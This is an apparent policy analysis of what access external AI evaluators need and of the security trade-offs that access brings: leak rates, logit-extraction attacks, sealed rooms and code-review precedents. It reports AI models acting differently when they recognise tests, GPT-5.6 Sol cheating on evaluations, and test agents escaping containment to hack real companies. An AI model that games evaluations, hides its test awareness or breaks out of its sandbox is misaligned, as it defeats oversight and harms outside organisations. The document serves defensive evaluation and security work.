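In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommended black-box access as the minimum for any audit. One advantage it claimed was that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee fails if the system can tell an audit from ordinary use, because a model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently.

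*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy statement Apollo Research wrote with the auditing nonprofit AVERI, bases its case mainly on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some of this awareness is "verbalized", meaning that the model writes in its chain of thought that the situation looks like a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark have all done this. An evaluator who can read the raw chain of thought can count such remarks.

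Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to find out whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When they removed passages about being tested, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of o3 would have shown that the model acted covertly, but could have understated how often. Standard black-box access does not allow this kind of editing, but evaluators don't need weights or activations to do it, only an interface for inserting text into the model's reasoning.

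Unverbalized awareness is harder to study. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that translates activations into words. It found signs of unverbalized awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model verbalized awareness in its reasoning 0.8% of the time. Using a newer tool, Anthropic found signs of unverbalized awareness 16% of the time. These rates depend on the tools, and nobody can check them against an independent record of what a model recognised. Anthropic's intervention experiments are stronger evidence. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

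A model's chain of thought may not show whether it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The newer model might be worse at recognising tests, or it might recognise them without writing it down. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the same model, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Access to activations could help evaluators tell which explanation is right, while more transcripts probably would not.

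Apollo Research therefore asks for, at minimum, access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards. It wants evaluators to get access to activations by default when there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants them to be able to use an equivalent of any method the company has for suppressing evaluation awareness. More generally, it says external evaluators should get the same kinds of access that the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

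The most persuasive of these requests is that external testers get the same access as internal ones. If Anthropic needed activations to interpret its own tests of Mythos Preview, an outsider who repeats those tests without activations will know less than Anthropic. A company could meet part of the request remotely by offering a version of the model whose awareness of being tested is suppressed. An evaluator could check that the suppression worked with access to the activations, but would otherwise have to trust the company's description.

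A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly weakens reassuring results, particularly about its honesty or obedience. Misbehaviour in a test is still evidence of misbehaviour, even if the model recognised the test. Awareness weakens capability results only if the model also holds back, and fine-tuning can partly correct for that. Apollo Research therefore goes further than its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that awareness materially affects every black-box result.

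Internal evidence can also mislead. Besides the probes that reacted to quirks of style, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, so the investigator pursued false leads. Apollo Research argues that signals in activations are harder to train away than visible behaviour. That may be true, but Taylor and colleagues had to forbid their red team from training models against white-box detectors, and they cite earlier work showing that such training can defeat the detectors. Outside evaluators who rely on activations would want to know whether the developer has trained the model against similar detectors, which they may not be able to tell from the model alone.

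### What pre-release tests can answer over an API

METR's 2026 evaluations show what an evaluator can learn about a model's capabilities without access to its internals. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which included the version without safeguards, concentrated on capability. METR thinks the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by what they can do than by their alignment, meaning whether their aims match their developer's intentions. It expects alignment to matter more as models become more capable.

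The raw chain of thought can help separate deliberate cheating from honest mistakes, but METR doesn't say which of its findings depended on it. Some of the cheating was visible in what the model did. For example, it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even after METR recognised the cheating, its time-horizon estimate depended on how it scored those attempts. More long tasks that are hard to exploit would have helped more than access to the model's activations.

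Such tasks are scarce even for models that anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

METR used five tasks to test whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in AI research, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this finding. API testing suits a capability question like this fairly well, although ten business days is half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose even for black-box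 access.

METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic did so with its own automated behavioural audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 achieved the best result of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic has also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to its alignment tests. Wider coverage makes the tests more likely to find a rare failure, and realistic scenarios should be harder to recognise as tests. But a record score could still be partly due to the model becoming better at recognising tests, and an outsider who sees only the outputs cannot tell how much.

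In its evaluation, METR also asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5. The evidence for this is in the company's records and in how its staff work, so evaluators could not find it even with complete access to the weights.

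## What can leak, and by which route

Deeper access puts more of a developer's secrets within an outsider's reach. How exposed they are depends on which asset might leak, by which route, and how fast that route can carry it. The same connection may take years to transmit a model's weights but a fraction of a second to transmit a password. A developer who cites "the risk of leaks" without naming the asset has therefore given little information about the risk.

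External evaluation puts four assets at stake:

- The weights. Whoever copies them can run the model indefinitely and train its safeguards away.
- The recipe, meaning the model's architecture and the methods by which the developer trained it. A competitor with enough computers could apply the recipe to its own models.
- Use of a model without its safeguards. A person with the right login can put such a model to work without possessing any part of it, until the developer cancels the login.
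- The evaluation findings, such as test results, transcripts and the prompts that defeated a safeguard. Evaluators produce these themselves, and remote evaluators usually keep them on their own computers.

### How long each asset takes to leave

Let S be the size of an asset in bytes, r the number of bytes a route carries per day, and f the share of those bytes that belong to the asset. Moving the asset takes S / (f × r) days.

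A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or a million megabytes (MB). The table applies the formula to that model and to two much smaller assets, with f set to 1. The sizes and rates are assumptions chosen to show orders of magnitude, and real systems will differ.

| Asset and assumed size | Route | Assumed rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB | One API account | 400 MB a day | 2,500 days |
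| Weights, 1 TB | All the traffic leaving an AI service | 400 GB a day | 2.5 days |
| Weights, 1 TB | A storage drive connected to the server | 1 GB a second | 17 minutes |
| Weights, 1 TB | Typing from a screen | 5 bytes a second | More than 6,000 years |
| Recipe, one page of 3,000 characters | Typing from a screen | 5 bytes a second | 10 minutes |
| Login key, 100 characters | Typing from a screen | 5 bytes a second | 20 seconds |

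The 2,500 days for an API account is a very cautious figure, because it is calculated as if every byte of output carried weights. An API normally returns the text a model writes, and a model cannot reproduce its own weights in that text. A thief would first have to break into the server and hide the weights in the output. If 1% of the output carried them, the transfer would take 250,000 days, or almost 700 years. Compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, would halve every transfer time for weights in the table.

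However, a thief who controls the servers is not limited to one account. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day, and this open channel is a security problem that the provider cannot solve by simply shutting it off. The largest services send out far more. *Text compression can help secure model weights* roughly estimates that Google's models wrote about 200 TB of text a month in mid-2025, assuming a tenth of the tokens they processed were output. At that rate, 1 TB goes out in under four hours, although the traffic is spread over many data centres.

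This is why some security researchers want to cap the total data leaving the servers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are much larger files than emails or source code. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker with complete control of the servers couldn't get the weights out. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, put GPT-4's weights at 2 TB, which would take 2,000 days to leave at 1 GB of unfiltered traffic a day. According to Rinberg, Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose.

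A download cap also limits what a remote evaluator can do. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 16,000 two-byte activations per token. A full record then takes 3.2 MB per token, so an evaluator allowed 400 MB a day could download the activations for 125 tokens, about one short paragraph. Remote white-box work under such a cap is practical only if the analysis runs on the developer's servers and the evaluator downloads summaries.

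Any route is fast enough to leak the recipe or a login key, so their safety depends on who can see them. An API user sees neither the training code nor the whiteboard in the research office, but someone who works in the building may see both. A capped API therefore protects weights well, while presence on the developer's premises exposes the recipe more than any other asset.

### What a customer can extract through an API

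A customer can extract part of a model through its API without breaking into any system. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models from the answers to their queries.

A language model multiplies its final list of h numbers by a matrix W, with l rows and h columns, to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. Every set of logits it can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, whatever the prompt. The model's width, h, is much smaller than l. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000.

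The attacker sends random prompts and records the logits. Only the first h logit vectors are linearly independent, where h is the model's hidden dimension, so the attacker can find h by counting them. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, then yields the final layer's weight matrix W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker therefore gets the layer but does not know which coordinates the rest of the model uses.

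The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. Some returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers worked out all the logits by changing those adjustments from query to query.

The attack cost under $20 for OpenAI's small models ada and babbage and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers recovered only the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the researchers deleted what they had extracted. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

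The layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it would hold about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Earlier methods extracted whole networks, but much smaller and simpler ones, and Carlini and colleagues explain that none scales to commercial language models. The attack arguably revealed more about the model's design than its weights, since a model's width is often a good clue to its total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

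Evaluators with grey-box access receive log-probabilities, so they may be able to carry out this attack. A developer can reduce the risk without bringing evaluators on site, by withholding control over token scores or limiting the number of queries.

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. Someone collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Hurel and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. The allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's API and did not include a break-in.

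The leak-rate calculation does not rule out distillation. At 400 MB a day, an evaluator could collect 8 GB of text in 20 business days, or about two billion tokens at four bytes each. That is less than 1% of the size of the weights but a large set of training examples. An evaluator who can read the raw chain of thought also gets better training material than the public, because the imitating model can learn from each step of the reasoning. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts should forbid evaluators to log data in ways that would help distillation. This is hard to enforce when the transcripts are stored on the evaluator's computers, since evaluators need to keep transcripts for their ordinary work. If the evaluator works on the developer's machines, the developer can at least keep the transcripts there.

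### Why the recipe is hard to guard

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how to protect the recipe, which it calls "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 20 experts and lists 44 kinds of attack. It explains that the recipe is worth stealing because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

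Stolen model weights give a thief a working model immediately, but that one model will become outdated. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang would therefore usually get more from the weights, while a rival laboratory might prefer the training method.

Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the recipe exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are short. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Most of the attacks that RAND added to its earlier list of ways to steal weights involve people and places, such as looking over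 someone's shoulder, drawing information out in conversation, or getting it from a former employee. The experts considered human intelligence, meaning spying that relies on people, the most serious threat.

An evaluator who sits among the developer's researchers is exposed to all this material, both by accident and by design. The developer cannot check what the evaluator remembers on leaving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that each person sees only what their work requires. Anthropic similarly withholds its model architecture from the METR staff in its offices.

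If the developer sends documents describing the recipe to a remote evaluator, they can leak through mistakes at the evaluator's organisation. METR (2026) puts information about architectures and training processes in the most sensitive of its four categories of data, so it evidently expects to hold such material. For a written recipe, a supervised visit could be safer than remote access because it avoids the extra copy, provided the visitor reads the documents in a reading room and does not sit among the research staff.

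### Security levels and risk ratings

How well a developer should guard an asset depends on who might try to steal it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues worked this out for weights in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which many later documents use as a reference. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, gives the number of attack routes as 38. The report also defines five security levels, each for a stronger class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions:

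| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed effort behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider needs far less |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
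| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe likely protection, and the claim is weaker at higher levels. A level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks in the class that level covers.

From level 2 of the scale upwards, weights may be stored only on servers, so a developer that gave an evaluator a copy on a laptop would fall below level 2 however well it guarded its own buildings. If it sent the copy to an outside server, the weights would be only as safe as the less secure of the two sites. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access counts as a possible insider, which is a level 3 problem. But every developer already has that problem with its own staff, and a few evaluators add little to it.

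RAND's levels for the recipe restrict where people may work. At level 4, employees may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At level 5, nobody may work on the most sensitive methods outside approved sites, so a developer at that level could not let a remote evaluator study them. It could still offer API access to the model, because RAND treats the weights and the recipe separately and expects that a company may choose a different level for each.

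Hurel and colleagues rated evaluators' access more directly. Their matrix combines each type of access with eight kinds of harm, including theft of the model, tampering and stolen credentials. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of its capabilities | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
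| Internals, reading only | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |
| Servers and networks | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The ratings describe how useful each type of access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is.

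The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and discussion among experts, including people from AI companies. Thirty-nine experts contributed, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Hurel and colleagues call the results "merely indicative" and hope that data from real evaluations will improve them. Many of the paper's examples come from other settings, such as attacks on business software, because few incidents involving evaluators are public.

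The matrix matches the leak-rate calculation on some points: reading the internals is the most dangerous type of access for model theft, and training data is the most dangerous for reconstruction. Its "medium" for theft through prompts and outputs refers largely to distillation. But the matrix doesn't account for the route, so reading activations over the internet has the same "high" rating for theft as reading them in a guarded room with no way to copy a file. A developer therefore cannot use the matrix to choose between on-site and remote access without adding its own estimate of how much each arrangement leaks.

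### Leaks that have happened

The best-known leaks of weights are those of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model. The recipients had complete copies, so they could leak the weights by uploading a file. Volkov and colleagues use the two leaks to argue for guarded rooms, but note that neither came from audit access.

Neither leak therefore shows that evaluators are careless. No comparable leak through a commissioned safety test is widely known, but this is weak evidence that evaluators are careful, because developers of closed models have rarely let evaluators hold weights.

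Information about training has leaked through a contractor. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that a company working for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Business Insider found no sign of malicious use.

METR, an external evaluator, had an API key stolen and its systems later probed. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held the key. The login protection failed without warning and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, took the key, and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, though the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

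METR explains why it was slow to notice the theft. Its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages during large evaluations, and not everyone could see on its usage dashboard when an account was hitting its limits. METR wasn't paying for its use, so there was no bill to attract attention, and keys of this kind had no spending limit. A developer would have similar trouble spotting a thief, because heavy, irregular use that would look suspicious on an ordinary customer's account is normal for an evaluator.

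The theft also provides a rough check on the assumed rate of 400 MB a day. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, $600,000 spent entirely on output buys 24 billion tokens, or about 96 GB of text. Over three weeks that is 4.6 GB a day, more than ten times the rate in the table, and 1 TB would take about 220 days. An API still protects weights well at this rate, but a developer that relies on a slow connection has to enforce a cap on the rate, even for an evaluator it trusts.

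The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR has separate barriers protecting its keys for non-public models, hidden chains of thought and models without safeguards. If the key had opened a model without safeguards, the thief could have had three weeks to use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, without needing the weights.

In early May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models. They searched its public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents for much of the work, and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it investigated.

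Around the same time, a bug exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data through METR's public website for reading transcripts, where anyone who discovered the bug could access it. The database was meant to hold data only from non-sensitive models, but some output from sensitive ones had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug or reached any private data.

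This account is METR's own. An outside security firm checked its findings on the stolen key, and several AI companies read the text before publication, which led to small wording changes. The post is still unusually frank, and more disclosures like it would be a better basis for risk ratings than workshops. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems, and added alerts for unusual key use.

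Both incidents involved assets that a remote evaluator must hold, a key and a store of results. If both had been kept on the developer's machines, METR's mistakes could not have exposed them. A developer can get part of that protection without bringing evaluators on site. For example, it can issue a key that works only from a particular locked-down laptop, so a thief who copied the key could not use it. Results are harder to protect this way, because an evaluator who cannot take any results away has little to publish. Some results, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard, are also short enough to remember.

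### Tests that reached real companies

Evaluations can also harm outsiders without leaking any secrets. In a cybersecurity test, an AI agent tries to break into computers that the tester has set up as targets. If those computers are accidentally connected to the internet, the agent may attack a real organisation instead. This risk could be called spillage, and it is separate from leaks because the victim may have no connection with the developer or the evaluator.

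The evaluator's location matters here because it often determines who builds the test environment. When an evaluator works over an API, the agent usually acts on the evaluator's own computers, so the developer depends on the evaluator's network settings.

In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its Muse Spark models had broken into another company's systems during testing. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm running the test. The error gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw at the other company. This explanation comes from Meta, which was Irregular's client. Still, Irregular specialises in security and its chief executive helped write RAND's report on protecting weights, so expertise evidently doesn't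 rule out such errors. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents. METR reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

Testing on the developer's premises might have helped in Meta's case. Meta's engineers could have checked the network themselves, with no risk of a setting going wrong in a handover between two organisations. But controlling the building, the servers and the staff was not enough to prevent an incident at OpenAI, which involved no outside contractor. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described this as a security incident "during model evaluation". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, OpenAI's teams had seen agents break out of test environments as early as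 May.

The two cases call for somewhat different precautions. Meta describes a connection that should not have been there, which a careful check by either party could have caught. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of an environment meant to contain them, so checking the settings gives less assurance. Physically disconnecting the test computers from the internet would address both problems, and a developer or an evaluator could do that on its own premises. However, an evaluator without the model's weights needs a connection to the developer's servers, so it cannot disconnect completely.

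Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments was a "losing battle". She said the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they are still as determined to beat the test. She called for minimum standards and for research into training models that have no motive to cheat.

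## Sealed rooms and air-gapped machines

A sealed room holds the evaluator, the test computers and the model, so the evaluation needs no outside connection. Guards control the door, nobody may bring in a phone or storage device, and the computers are usually air-gapped, meaning they have no physical connection to any outside network.

### The proposal for secure reading rooms

Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford want auditors to study a model's internals without making its weights easy to leak. They suggest copying the aerospace and nuclear industries and the intelligence services, which handle secret material in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Visitors typically hand over their phones and belongings at the entrance. The room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, armed guards protect it, and staff regularly search it for devices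 left behind.

These rules restrict what enters and leaves the room but let auditors work as they wish inside, so the developer doesn't have to build a safe interface for each operation. Volkov and colleagues consider this simpler and more robust than cryptographic methods, which nobody yet knows how to scale to the largest models. They also hope that rooms with enough computing power will give academics access to frontier models for safety research.

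The post is an opinion piece with no cost analysis. It does not establish whether working in a SCIF would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten, so the claim that such rooms could "easily be cost-effective" has little support. Developers could avoid construction by borrowing existing SCIFs at universities or setting up temporary ones. One reviewer of the post said, from personal experience, that policy staff at the US Department of Defense assume AI developers will use SCIFs at some point.

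### An evaluation inside the room

Volkov and colleagues don't describe a procedure, so the one below is hypothetical. In it, the developer owns the room, and an outside team wants to know whether a model deliberately underperforms on hacking tasks.

1. **Import.** The team sends its test tasks, analysis code and a list of the software it needs. The developer's security staff inspect everything, copy it to a new drive and carry the drive into the room, where it stays.
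2. **Entry.** The evaluators show identification and leave phones, watches and laptops in lockers. Inside, they use terminals with no working ports.
3. **Running the model.** The evaluators compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the developer has given them. They then run the tasks with the safeguards on and off, and save every transcript to a disk in the room.
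4. **Inspecting internals.** They record activations while the model works. At 3.2 megabytes per token, the figure assumed earlier for a model with 100 layers, a million tokens fill 3.2 terabytes. Disks in the room can hold that easily, while a remote evaluator with a limit of 400 megabytes a day would need almost 22 years to download it. The evaluators also train a copy of the model on correct demonstrations to see whether its scores jump.
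5. **Review.** They write up their results on a computer in the room, and a reviewer checks the text for secrets. A table of scores should pass easily. A transcript containing a working cyberattack probably would not.
6. **Exit.** The evaluators leave with the approved pages, and the drives stay behind. They also leave with whatever they remember, which only a non-disclosure agreement protects.

Suppose the evaluators discover the next day that their scoring script counted some correct answers as failures. If the transcripts are still in the room, the evaluators can rescore them, but they first have to get a corrected script through inspection and visit again. If the mistake was in the tasks, they also have to rerun the model.

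### Difficulties that engineering can solve

A frontier model needs far more memory than a desktop computer has. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, plus more memory to run. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight because it also stores gradients and running averages, so training the whole model would take 16 terabytes, or 200 of these chips. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less.

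A developer could keep the chips in an isolated part of a data centre and connect them by a private cable to terminals in the sealed room. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, using its Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. The laboratory uses o3 for research and is not evaluating it, but the installation shows that a frontier model can run on a closed network.

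An agent being tested may have to install software, read documentation, search websites or attack a practice network, so the developer and evaluators have to bring copies of all these into an air-gapped room. Many automated tests also use a second model to write prompts or grade answers. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator, for example, ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The room would need a local copy of that model too. Setting this up takes considerable work, but the parties can reuse most of it in later evaluations. In return, an agent that escapes its test environment cannot reach a real company, provided the isolation holds.

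Inspecting the evaluators' software is slow because a testing program may depend on hundreds of third-party packages, and nobody can read all that code for each visit. The developer and evaluators could agree on a standard set of approved software and then inspect only the changes. Malicious code is also less dangerous on an air-gapped machine because it can't send the weights over a network. It could still falsify results, interfere with the next team's work or hide data in the files evaluators ask to take out. A developer could therefore inspect incoming software less strictly if it checked outgoing files closely and reset the computers after each visit.

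### Limits that come from isolation

A simulated internet is finite and goes out of date. An agent may realise it is being tested because searches return few results, no website has today's news, or strangers never reply to its emails. More detailed simulations make this less likely but can't reproduce live services and people. Sealed rooms are therefore better suited to testing capabilities and studying a model's internals than to testing how a model behaves when it believes its actions have real effects.

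Isolation also makes every correction slower. If an evaluation needs k corrections and each one takes d days to pass inspection, the delay is k × d days. Five corrections at two days each would take ten days, half of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum for black-box access. Evaluators can reduce k by rehearsing on a model with public weights, and the developer can reduce d by hiring more inspectors, but d can't fall to zero while someone has to check what comes in. Evaluators in the room also can't look up a new paper or send an odd transcript to a specialist colleague.

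A similar conflict arises over what evaluators can take out of the room. More detail helps outsiders check the evaluators' conclusions, but it also makes a leaked secret more likely. Software can help a reviewer search the text, but somebody still has to decide whether a sentence about the model reveals a trade secret or supports a finding about its safety.

### What code review rooms have delivered

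Secured rooms for reading confidential software code have existed for years. In US patent cases, one company often needs to examine a rival's source code, the human-readable text of a program. The Northern California federal court's model protective order requires the owner to provide the code on a secured computer, in a secured room with no internet access. The other side may not copy the code to any device, but it may request printouts of limited portions for court papers. The owner may watch the reviewers, but only to prevent copying.

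Competitors accept this arrangement partly because a judge can punish anyone who breaks the rules or withholds code. An evaluator working in a developer's room by invitation has no such protection. The patent expert also has an easier technical task, because they can learn much of what a program does by reading it. Nobody can read a list of weights that way, so an AI evaluator has to run the model.

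Software vendors including Microsoft and the Russian security company Kaspersky run code transparency centres for governments and large customers. At Kaspersky's centres, visitors can read source code, build the program from it, and compare the result with the version on sale. Without this comparison, a vendor could show visitors clean code and sell something else. The vendor still chooses whom to admit and what to show them.

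The UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) has a much fuller public record. British officials worried that the Chinese state could use Huawei's telecommunications equipment for spying or sabotage. The centre, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belongs to Huawei's UK subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directs its work, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, and an oversight board publishes reports on it.

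Much of the board's attention went to "binary equivalence". A computer runs a binary, the machine-readable program that a build process produces from source code. To check that the inspected code matches the equipment in use, the centre builds its own binary and compares it with the installed one. This works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source always gives the same binary. The annual reports describe slow progress:

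- **2018.** The NCSC wanted every Huawei product in the UK to have repeatable builds, so that the centre could "routinely" show that installed binaries matched its source code, as Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reported. The centre also found that Huawei had too little control over security-critical software from other companies.
- **2019.** The board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). It still couldn't properly verify that the code Huawei supplied for review was the code in its equipment. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* adds that identical hardware could run different builds in different parts of a network, so some machines might lack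 security fixes that others had.
- **2020.** The centre had found significantly more vulnerabilities than in 2018, including one of "national significance" that was fixed before anyone exploited it. The board had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its plan to correct the underlying problems, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*.
- **2021.** The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on binary equivalence during the previous year. But Huawei's products had shown no overall improvement towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

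The centre was good at finding faults but much less able to get Huawei to correct their causes. After years of access, it was still trying to establish that the code it inspected matched the code on installed equipment. That difficulty came from Huawei's build process, and giving the inspectors more source code would not have solved it. AI evaluators have an easier first step, because they can compare the hashes of two weights files without building anything. They still need a way to learn which file the public service uses and which filters surround it. Whether they can find out depends largely on the developer's decisions about the evaluation.

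The 2019 report also stated a general requirement that all the centre's staff hold Developed Vetting, one of the highest British security clearances. Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) questioned the need for this, since the code was not especially secret, and speculated that the real purpose might be to find weaknesses for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to exploit. The blog offered no evidence, but an AI developer could reasonably worry about the same conflict of interest if its evaluator belongs to an agency that also conducts cyberattacks.

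### Taking the model to a classified facility

Some tests use information that a government will not show to a company, so the model has to be brought to the government. In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give dangerous help with nuclear technology. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

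NNSA did share some of what it learned from the tests with Anthropic. After a year of testing, it gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude.

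Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with NNSA, and NNSA could not share its classified material with Anthropic, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. On real conversations it made mistakes that the test had not revealed, such as flagging discussions of news from the Middle East. Anthropic says that real conversations were often less clear-cut than the invented prompts.

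Los Alamos has a more complete version of the reverse arrangement, though it is for research rather than evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes an agreement under which researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share an OpenAI model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to a press article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed security.

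A developer that delivers its weights in this way gives up sole custody of them, and their security then depends partly on the government's guards and computers. The developer also can't cancel access remotely or monitor prompts and outputs from its own offices. It can recover some of this control by sending staff with security clearances. For a separate contract covering classified military use, OpenAI says that its cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved.

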